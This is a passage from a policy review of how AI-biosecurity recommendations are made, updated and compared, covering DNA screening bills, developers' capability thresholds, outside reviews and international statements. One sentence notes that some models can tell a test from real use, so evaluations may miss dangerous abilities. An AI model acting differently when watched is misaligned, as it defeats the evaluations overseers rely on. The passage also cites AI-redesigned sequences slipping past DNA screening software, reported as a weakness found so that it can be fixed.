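Congress had not passed either bill by 12 November, when NTI called for a law to cover everyone the policy leaves out. NTI wants sponsors to combine S. 3741 with H.R. 10197, presumably the House bill from Pfluger and Houlahan, early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so members would have to reintroduce them.

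NTI's preferred law would apply to every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding. The Department of Commerce would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, twice as often as the minimum in the White House policy. NIST would have the authority to test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

A law would also last longer than the November policy, which a future president can revise as easily as Trump replaced Biden's framework. That framework's purchasing rule had been in effect for nine days when Trump ordered the change. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) finds support for screening in both parties and in the industry, but sees congressional gridlock as an obstacle. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the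 rules that govern them.

### Rules outside the United States

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, similar to the American guidance of 2010 and 2023. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding requirements as part of a European Biotech Act. Like S. 3741, the proposal would regulate suppliers directly instead of relying on research grants. Hopkins also lists New Zealand among the places with efforts parallel to those in the United States.

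American rules may affect foreign companies before their own governments act, because suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to meet the American standard. Hopkins thinks this commercial pressure could spread screening without a treaty, and recommends aligning US rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization so that companies can follow a common standard.

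The pressure will be weakest on suppliers with few American customers. RAND worries that refused orders will go abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China. That figure is a share of companies, not of DNA sold, and some of those companies may already screen voluntarily.

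## How recommendations are updated

The White House intends to review its DNA screening policy at least every four years. Some other bodies publish new editions of their advice on a schedule, while others add items to an existing list. AI companies have policies that allow a test result to trigger stronger safeguards without another meeting. These procedures differ considerably in speed and in who can check the result.

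### Scheduled editions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is part of a series that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the series, and more than 100 experts guided the latest edition. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then review a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The writers don't recommend policies, so a new edition updates the evidence that other advisers use, but not their advice.

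The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio considered the field to be moving too fast for a single yearly publication, and his team issued the first of two shorter Key Updates. It reported that several leading developers had added safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a precaution. The second Key Update followed in November and dealt with the safeguards themselves. Bengio wrote in its foreword that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

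The full edition of February 2026 brought the biological findings together.

| Subject | Judgement in February 2026 | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons development | Evidence suggests substantially more than the internet alone provides, but larger studies must confirm this | A study by Anthropic using substitute tasks, and new question-and-answer tests |
| Scientific research | AI "co-scientists" can support leading scientists and rediscover unpublished findings | Systems from several research groups |
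| Design of viruses | A biological model can generate a substantially modified virus | A laboratory demonstration with a virus that infects bacteria |
| Developers' precautions | Several companies could not rule out meaningful help to novices | The companies' own tests before release |
| Who gains most | Still disputed, as between novices and people with expertise | No decisive study |

The first row is the most important change, and it depends heavily on evidence from one company. Earlier uplift studies had found small effects or none, and their results were generally not statistically significant. The 2026 recommendations gave those studies less weight because the samples were small and possibly unrepresentative, and because better models soon appeared. The main evidence for a larger effect was a study that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.

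The results of the trial with 153 novices came out in the same month as the new edition. The trial was too small to refute the judgement in the first row, but it was the kind of larger study the writers had asked for, and it didn't confirm what the earlier evidence suggested. The writers would probably have worded that passage differently if they had written it a few weeks later.

The 2026 edition's summary of changes since January 2025 omits a change of emphasis. The first edition gave the relative ease of obtaining materials as one reason for particular concern about chemical and biological weapons. The 2026 edition includes equipment and regulated materials among the barriers that some experts think still hold novices back. Both statements could be true, since the materials may be easier to obtain than those for a nuclear weapon but still hard for a beginner to get.

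*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia comparison of the two editions, describes a "fundamental shift" from concerns to concrete developments. That description is fair for developers' precautions and virus design, but too strong for uplift, where the main dispute has changed little. The author is also sceptical about the claims for AI co-scientists.

### Adding to a standing list

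An organisation can add an item to its list of recommendations without revising the rest. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, now based at the Atlantic Council. In January 2021 it published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, which listed technology priorities for defending against biological threats. The commission held a public meeting on AI on 4 June 2026 and added AI as the sixteenth priority in July.

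The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for six kinds of investment. Three would use AI for defence: in disease surveillance, in diagnosis and treatment, and in working out where an outbreak came from. The other three would guard against misuse through tools that trace AI-generated sequences, secure testing of models before deployment, and screening wherever a digital design could become physical material. The Commission gives no costs or deadlines.

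The Commission produced the text in only a month, and the evidence is thin. It writes that people with modest scientific backgrounds produced much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model, but it cites no study for this. It leaves out the novice trial, which had been public for about five months and tested laboratory work rather than written plans. It cites the Virology Capabilities Test when calling for repeatable uplift trials, but that test measures how well models answer questions, not how much they help people. Three of the sources in its seven endnotes are OpenAI announcements.

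The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* describes the Commission as advocating for its own recommendations at the highest levels of government, so the addition is more useful as a case for spending than as a review of the evidence. The investments may still be worthwhile.

### Thresholds that respond to tests

A developer that uses a capability threshold decides in advance which test results will lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It may also strengthen them if the results are too uncertain.

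OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a model a "High" rating if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". In July 2025 OpenAI applied that rating in biology to ChatGPT Agent, and later to GPT-5-Thinking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" and described its approach as precautionary. Expert opinion had changed quickly. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, a review in December 2024 found no immediate risk from the models then available. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models were approaching the high-risk level.

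In May 2025, after its models did better on tests, Anthropic had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4 and activated protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had run the tests itself, and it then judged the protections against its own policy, arguing in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that they met the standard.

By 2026 Anthropic had two levels for chemical and biological weapons:

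- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model at this level could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy one.
- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model at this level could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as having reached the first level but not the second, CB-2. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Anthropic also seems to have introduced no new automated CB-2 test since 28 May.

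One existing automated test may underestimate the model. In a task on designing RNA sequences, human participants could spend two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and a budget of one million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). By the critique's estimate, the humans had two to ten times as many resources. The gap looks even larger in cost, since at the prices the critique quotes, a million tokens cost $50, while two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour would cost $300 to $750. These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out the model's computer hardware. A test with a larger budget would be easy to run and could show whether the existing one underestimates the model.

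Test scores have other limits. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can interpret those results, but companies often publish too little about their other tests for anyone to know what a score means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a reporting standard under which developers would explain what each test covers, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Even a well-reported test can miss a dangerous ability, because some models can now distinguish a test from real use.

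### Rewriting the policy, and letting outsiders check it

A company can also change how it responds to a test result. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and, Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same test result could therefore lead to a weaker response than before, even if the evidence about biology had not changed.

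The new policy also relies on regular Risk Reports, which give outsiders more to examine. A later Anthropic report has a section on how the company's measures against novel chemical and biological weapons have changed since the previous report. Few expert groups use this simple way of showing what they have revised.

SecureBio, which had helped reanalyse the novice trial, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called the review "the first of its kind", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. Critics of the Mythos 5.1 assessment cite the review as a model for future ones, in which an assessor would see all the non-public data behind a company's decision, ask follow-up questions and publish conclusions. A reviewer who saw only a redacted report could check whether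 its argument was consistent, but not whether the missing evidence supported it.

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the most common tests in AI developers' biological evaluations. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe building such tools as a central part of its work. This work gives SecureBio the expertise to notice a weak evaluation, but SecureBio may also have a stake in how much weight people give to its own. *Five Things* (2026) reports that SecureBio also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the model outperformed every model it had tested before.

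Outside review can lead a company to revise its case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. The section was about automated research, not biology, but the procedure could work equally well for biological risk.

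So far, such reviews happen only when the company invites them. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. Three months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose results on an ongoing basis. If such a rule specifically covered biological risks, a company could not choose a full review for one release and skip it for the next.

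### From meeting to publication

Advice from meetings can be out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic alone released at least four models between February and early September 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1). The average gap was a little over two months, which gives a rough idea of how much can change during a delay.

| Meeting | Publication | Delay | New Anthropic models at that pace |
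|---|---|---|---|
| Washington roundtable, June 2025 | January 2026 | About seven months | About three |
| RAND and Helena workshop, January 2026 | May 2026 | About four months | One or two |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, June 2026 | July 2026 | About one month | None or one |

The full delay is longer because the studies discussed at a meeting usually concern older models. But many releases don't change the advice. Advice to check who is ordering DNA will probably remain sound for years, although a statement about what chatbots can't do may be wrong after the next release.

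The need for consensus explains only part of the delay. INHR took about 19 months from its working group's first meeting to produce a list with fourteen endorsers, and much of the wording was loose enough for governments to interpret as they liked. The Washington participants didn't have to endorse anything, but their report still took seven months, partly because the Federation of American Scientists added its own analysis. The Commission was much quicker but overlooked the largest relevant trial, and a few more weeks and a careful outside reviewer would have been worthwhile.

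Bengio's team describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. One way to reduce the problem is to revise findings more often than recommendations. A body could report every few months on what models can do, and reopen its recommendations only when a finding warranted it. The Key Updates already provide frequent findings, and the National Academies' if-then approach names conditions that should prompt a new assessment. Neither obliges anyone to change a safeguard. Company thresholds can require a change within weeks, but the companies control those thresholds.

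### Checking what happened to earlier advice

A revised recommendation is of little use if nobody knows what happened to the previous one. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological safeguards had not covered an internal channel used by contractors, which carried about 133 million chats in that time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of Anthropic's own models searched the messages and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

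Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That may be right, and the company deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it also wrote the safeguard policy, missed the gap for most of a year and then investigated it. Outside experts sometimes see such material in advance. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a US security research institute, reviewed a later Anthropic report on possible attempts to build biological weapons before the company published it. But reading a finished report is a much weaker check than testing whether the safeguards are switched on.

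Britain has a more regular procedure for following up on government promises. In the 2023 *UK Biological Security Strategy*, ministers promised that a dedicated minister would report regularly to Parliament. The strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats, with AI as only one part. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience notes that the strategy also gives an external advisory board an audit role and names a lead department for each of 15 outcomes, so members of Parliament know which department to ask if an outcome is late. INHR's twenty recommendations have no equivalent, since they leave each government to decide who is responsible.

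In October 2024, McFadden (2024), a minister in the new Labour government, told Parliament that the government had adopted its predecessor's strategy and kept the aim of making the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. In the first full implementation report, which covered June 2023 to June 2025, the UK government recognised that AI-enabled scientific tools could speed up drug and vaccine development but also introduce new risks of misuse. It published a second report, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) update, on 14 July 2026.

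In both reports, the government describes its own work, so outside criticism is still necessary. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* calls the strategy world-leading but argues that Britain has not yet built a response equal to the threat. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* says the real test was always whether investment would match the ambition. A list of completed activities can't show that without spending figures and some evidence that the activities worked.

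The Council on Strategic Risks has followed the strategy for longer than most. In 2023 it welcomed the strategy as an important step but warned that it would need "sustained attention on implementation". Christopher East has since written a stocktake for the Council on what became of the plans, which Homeland Security Newswire summarises. Returning to the same document after a few years is inexpensive and lets a reviewer compare the results with concerns raised in advance. However, the Council cannot make a department respond, so its review works only if ministers or Parliament take it up.

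Mauroni, in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, calls the US government "remarkably bad" at reports that compare results with earlier plans, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly explained how to write them. When the replacement for the DNA screening framework was almost a year late, a senator wrote to the White House to ask whether it existed.

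## How recommendations compare across countries and bodies

Most of the advice described so far came from American and British organisations. Chinese and European bodies have written their own, and in 2026 two international groups looked for measures that both the United States and China could support. Nearly everyone who considers DNA screening supports it, but some bodies give detailed advice on open models while others give none.

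### What American and Chinese experts agreed on

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) is a non-governmental organisation. In November 2025, NTI and CACDA held an unofficial dialogue in Beijing with experts from both countries' universities, companies and non-governmental groups. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) followed in February. It asks "the international community" to:

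1. cooperate on preventing non-state actors from misusing biology
2. join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from AIxBio, and find practical solutions
3. invest in biosecurity innovation, including technical guardrails for AIxBio
4. pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the customers who place them
5. support experts in developing joint standards for overseeing research that could be misused
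6. develop national and international frameworks against mirror life
7. train the next generation of biosecurity leaders through exchanges and workshops.

NTI and CACDA agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural living things. Nobody has made such an organism, but some biologists fear that immune systems would not recognise one.

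The fourth priority is the firmest, but each country would adapt screening to its own laws and practices, so the Chinese and American rules could differ considerably. Only two of the seven priorities mention AI, and the statement does not cover model testing, open release or training data.

NTI and CACDA's recommendations also cover only non-state actors, such as terrorists, and leave out state programmes. This probably made the text easier to negotiate, because Chinese and American experts can agree that terrorists shouldn't have biological weapons without discussing what either government suspects the other of doing.

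Few of the ideas in the joint statement were new. NTI had already gathered experts in Amsterdam in 2025 to discuss DNA screening, AI guardrails and mirror life (NTI, 2025). The Amsterdam participants were more specific, and wanted minimum standards for checking customers, a "sandbox" for testing AI guardrails, and reviews of mirror life research before publication. The joint statement mainly added a Chinese signature, from CACDA's secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng. Jaime Yassif, then a vice president of NTI, signed for the American side.

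### The London statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of prominent AI scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in October 2023. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The participants signed a statement, which Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute in Beijing, published on its news page *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

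The signatories worried most about hacking. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities that states have within a year, and thought biology was following the same pattern more slowly. Like NTI and CACDA, they considered only non-state actors.

The signatories' account of the biological evidence is mostly careful. They write that in two years the leading AI systems went from well below the level of specialists with doctorates to above it on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They claim only that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps" of practical work. This fits the trial with 153 novices, though they don't mention that hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks. They also write that genome models have generated "novel viable organisms". If they mean the viruses that infect bacteria, "organisms"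 may overstate the result, since biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.

The signatories recommend that developers of closed models strengthen refusals, verify users' identities and monitor for misuse. For open-weight models, they recommend filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, because few other measures still work after release. They concede that filtering alone is not a lasting solution, but think it could slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers develop something better.

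Tsinghua AIR's text would reserve the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets for validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, until wider defences mature. This gives governments a reason to relax the limits later, which most proposals for restricted access don't provide. However, the signatories don't define "mature", so the temporary limits could easily become permanent.

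They also want the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to measure uplift for experts and novices. Authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. They call mandatory DNA screening an "immediate priority".

The cyber recommendations are stronger than the biological ones. For hacking, the signatories want a legal agreement under which certain abilities would trigger tests and delay a model's release. For biology, they would give authorities a chance to test a model but don't specify what should happen if the results are bad. INHR and CNAS (2025) left a similar gap. The signatories may have considered delays less urgent for biology because they expected the danger later, but a later danger would also leave more time to negotiate an agreement.

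### China's framework and the Tianjin guidelines

China's national advice on AI safety comes from a standards committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The committee published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 and replaced it with version 2.0 a year later. Both versions are guidance, not law, and cover AI in general, with biological weapons as one of many dangers.

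Under Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, developers must not train models on sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). This rule is hard to apply because much of the knowledge relevant to a biological weapon is also ordinary microbiology.

In version 2.0, TC260 warns that models learn from broad datasets that may include the basics of such weapons, and that some systems can also look up further material, according to a passage quoted in China Daily. Extremists or terrorists could then use the model to design, make or use a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, finds the discussion of catastrophic risks deeper than in version 1.0. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance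 Framework 2.0* that TC260 also rewrote its safety guidelines to give detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's development and use.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are older and concern scientists, not AI models. Their ten principles and standards of conduct are meant to prevent the misuse of research without hindering useful work. The guidelines began as a document that China and Pakistan submitted in 2018. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it further in discussions with scientists from 21 countries, and China's UN ambassador sent the result to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021).

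The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering, endorsed the guidelines. The endorsement adds little independent support because, as the partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* explains, its coordinator had helped draft and edit the text. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins had also worked in close liaison with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, which is a good reason to think that both governments could accept the guidelines.

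The guidelines predate ChatGPT. A code of conduct can only influence people who care about following it, so it could help a biologist decide whether to publish a sensitive dataset but would have much less influence on an anonymous user who downloads a model trained on that dataset.

### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, with input from companies, academics and civil society. Companies choose whether to sign, but the law applies to them either way.

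The code's safety chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. EU law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the example threshold that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for biological models in 2024. The developer must examine whether the model could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to obtain. It must then evaluate the model (usually with help from independent outside experts), reduce the risk to an acceptable level and report serious incidents.

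The companies themselves define what level of risk is acceptable, subject to supervision by the EU's AI Office. They must reassess their safety plans at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think a plan no longer works. Releasing a model openly does not exempt it from these requirements if it carries systemic risk.

The code doesn't cover DNA orders, and it excludes most specialised biological models because they are not general-purpose. A small genome model could therefore fall outside the code even if it were more useful to a weapons designer than a chatbot.

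### Testbiotech and environmental risk

Testbiotech is a small institute in Munich that assesses the risks of genetic engineering. Its paper *… far beyond any control or prediction* (Juhas, Bauer-Panskus and Then, 2026) concentrates on companies and scientists who openly release engineered plants, animals and microbes into the environment, whereas most groups concentrate on someone who wants to start an outbreak.

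Juhas and colleagues fear that organisms modified with the help of AI could spread and damage ecosystems for years or even permanently. In one of their examples, researchers used AI to compare about 70,000 ways of changing 21 genes in poplar trees, then chose seven to make wood that is easier to process. Vetting customers would achieve nothing here, because the customers are who they claim to be and have nothing to hide.

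They propose ten measures, adapted from a list in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar:

- Governments would spend a fixed share of technology funding on independent risk research, and would widen their technology assessments to cover long-term effects and whether a product is needed at all.
- Machines that make DNA or RNA would have to contain monitoring software, and users of the riskiest tools and genetic information would face strict conditions.
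- Authorities would get more staff and expertise, non-governmental groups would get money for their own projects, and industry would have less influence over research.
- International treaties would help curb the spread of high-risk applications.
- Patents would no longer reward environmentally risky releases or certain ethically troubling research.
- Under a stronger precautionary principle, scientists facing serious uncertainty would choose safer alternatives, avoid irreversible steps and stop projects that were too uncertain.

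The last measure differs most from the other lists. INHR warns repeatedly against holding back innovation, whereas Juhas and colleagues would stop some projects before anyone had shown them to be harmful. That makes more sense for a plant that can reproduce in the wild than for a computer model that a host can switch off. They hardly discuss one drawback, which is that the safer alternative may be an existing crop that needs more pesticide.

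The EU was planning to exempt many gene-edited plants from risk assessment, partly on the basis of a threshold of 20 genetic changes. In *The convergence of genetic engineering and AI* (2026), Testbiotech calls on legislators to reject the plan and warns that AI could design plants that stay below the threshold but have traits new to the environment. This is a good objection to any rule that counts changes without considering what they do. The Greenpeace Environment Foundation supported the work, so it is likely to reflect an opponent's view of genetic engineering.

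### The talks on the Biological Weapons Convention

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's topics include verification and a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, which could advise members on AI. The group has discussed making this mechanism a body open to every member, a smaller panel of experts, or some combination of the two. Countries with few specialists might trust an open body more, but a small panel could probably work faster.

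The group decides by consensus, so one country can block a plan that all the others support. Its final deadline is the next review conference, due no later than 2027. At the end of 2025 the convention still had neither an advisory mechanism nor a verification system.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would pioneer an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how the system would work. AI might be able to compare countries' declarations with scientific papers and trade records and flag inconsistencies for people to investigate. Using it to establish the purpose of a laboratory's work would be much harder. Goldsmith notes in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that legitimate medical research can conceal weapons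 work, and an AI system would have to interpret the same ambiguous evidence as a human inspector.

Members would also have to agree on who builds the system, which data it uses and what happens after it raises an alarm. A country might reasonably refuse to let a rival's software evaluate its vaccine laboratories. The advisory mechanism that INHR asked governments to consider is less ambitious and probably easier to negotiate.

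Members of the InterAcademy Partnership and other scientists have also wanted the convention to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, as the partnership urges in *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. Endorsement could encourage more universities to use them, but the guidelines would still be a code of conduct for scientists.

### The main documents side by side

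"None" means that a document leaves the item out, and a dash means that the point is uncertain. The NTI row combines NTI's 2023 report with its 2026 framework for managed access.

| Document | Addressee | Models covered | Evaluations | Open models | Data limits | DNA screening | Rule for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | US defence department and AI Safety Institute | Biological | When set conditions appear | – | None in its examples, only monitoring of new datasets | – | Reassess when a condition appears |
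| NTI | Governments and developers | Both kinds | By developers | Freely available at the lowest risk level, vetted users above it | Research on possible controls | Legally required | A forum would watch for new risks |
| INHR | Governments | Both kinds | Required | Consider limits | Possible for openly released models | Policies, perhaps laws | None |
| RAND strategy | Mainly the US government | Open models and sensitive systems | – | Safeguards that resist tampering, if feasible | Restrict dangerous information | More products, and customers | – |
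| NTI and CACDA | International community | AIxBio in general | Joint risk assessment, no model tests | None | None | Mandatory, in line with domestic law | None |
| London statement | States and developers | Mainly general-purpose | National capacity, with early access | Filter training data | Validated users only, for now | Mandatory | None, but limits on access are temporary |
| EU code | Companies with the most capable models | General-purpose | Required, usually with outside experts | Same safety duties | Filtering is one option | None | Companies reassess their plans yearly |
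| China's framework | AI developers, providers and users | AI in general | More rigorous testing (version 1.0) | – | No training on weapons data (version 1.0) | – | New version after a year, interval uncertain |
| Commission on Biodefense | US government | AI in general | Secure tests before deployment | – | – | Wherever designs become physical | Adds items to a standing list |

Much of the variation arises because each body was given a different task. The White House asked for a study of biological design tools, so the National Academies largely left out chatbots. The EU code largely leaves out biological models because the AI Act regulates general-purpose ones. A country that copied only one of these documents would leave one kind of model largely unaddressed. The EU code also omits DNA screening, because the European Commission put its screening proposals into a separate biotechnology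 law.

Recommendations also depend on who takes part. The London meeting was mainly for AI scientists, and its advice on training data and open-weight models is much more precise than NTI and CACDA's. Experts in arms control and biosecurity led the Beijing dialogue, which may explain why they covered laboratory research and mirror life instead. INHR needed the agreement of fourteen organisations, including a Chinese university and a Guinean development centre, and used looser verbs than RAND, whose team could write a strategy without such endorsements.

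The effect of funding is harder to judge. The US Department of Defense paid for the academies' study, a fund for global catastrophic risks supported INHR, and Greenpeace's foundation supported Testbiotech. Each group's advice matches its funder's interests, but that alone doesn't show that the money changed any of it.

The clearest disagreement is over open models. Goldsmith sees them as a rare opportunity for the United States and China to cooperate, because a dangerous open model belongs to no single state and could harm all of them. He even wants American intelligence agencies to remain willing to share warnings with China. NTI and CACDA do not address the subject, which may mean that agreement is harder than he hopes, or only that the Beijing group had other priorities.

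### Does agreement count as independent evidence?

Six of the nine documents clearly recommend DNA screening. Several of the groups that wrote them have people and partners in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if six separate groups had examined the question.

NTI wrote two of the six sets of recommendations, each with different partners. It also helped establish IBBIS, which endorsed a third set, INHR's list. The Johns Hopkins and Tianjin centres that developed the guidelines for scientists also endorsed INHR's list. Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin spoke at the list's launch and had earlier signed NTI's open statement of July 2025. Yassif, Bengio and Yao also signed that statement.

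Bengio's name appears especially often. He co-founded the series of meetings behind the London statement, helped chair the drafting of the EU code, and chairs the international series of reports on the evidence about AI safety. The London statement also repeats, in similar words, three warnings that NTI's signatories had made nine months earlier: that AI could lower barriers, raise the ceiling of harm, and help design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature.

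The six documents therefore represent perhaps three separate sources of support. The documents from NTI, from NTI with CACDA, and from INHR count as one source together with the London statement, and RAND and the Commission on Biodefense are the other two. Even three may be too many, because RAND ran the Paris workshop with NTI, and the Commission is based at the Atlantic Council, which hosted a panel with INHR.

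Testbiotech, an institute that worries about ecosystems, distrusts the biotechnology industry and wants less industry influence, also recommends controls on DNA synthesis machines. Its agreement is weaker independent evidence than its distrust of industry suggests, because it adapted its list from one by Suleyman, an AI executive, and Bhaskar.

None of this makes the advice wrong, since specialists in a small field are bound to know one another and a good idea will spread among them. Some of the agreement is also informative. CACDA could have refused to support mandatory screening, so its signature shows that at least one established Chinese arms control group finds the idea acceptable, whoever proposed it first. That is more useful to a country deciding what to raise in negotiations than another American endorsement.

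Signatures can't establish whether screening works. The 2025 experiment in which AI-redesigned sequences got past screening software was more informative, because it found a specific weakness that companies could fix. Similarly, many of the bodies rely on the same few studies of chatbots and novices to judge uplift, so one larger trial with newer models would improve estimates of the danger more than ten more joint statements.
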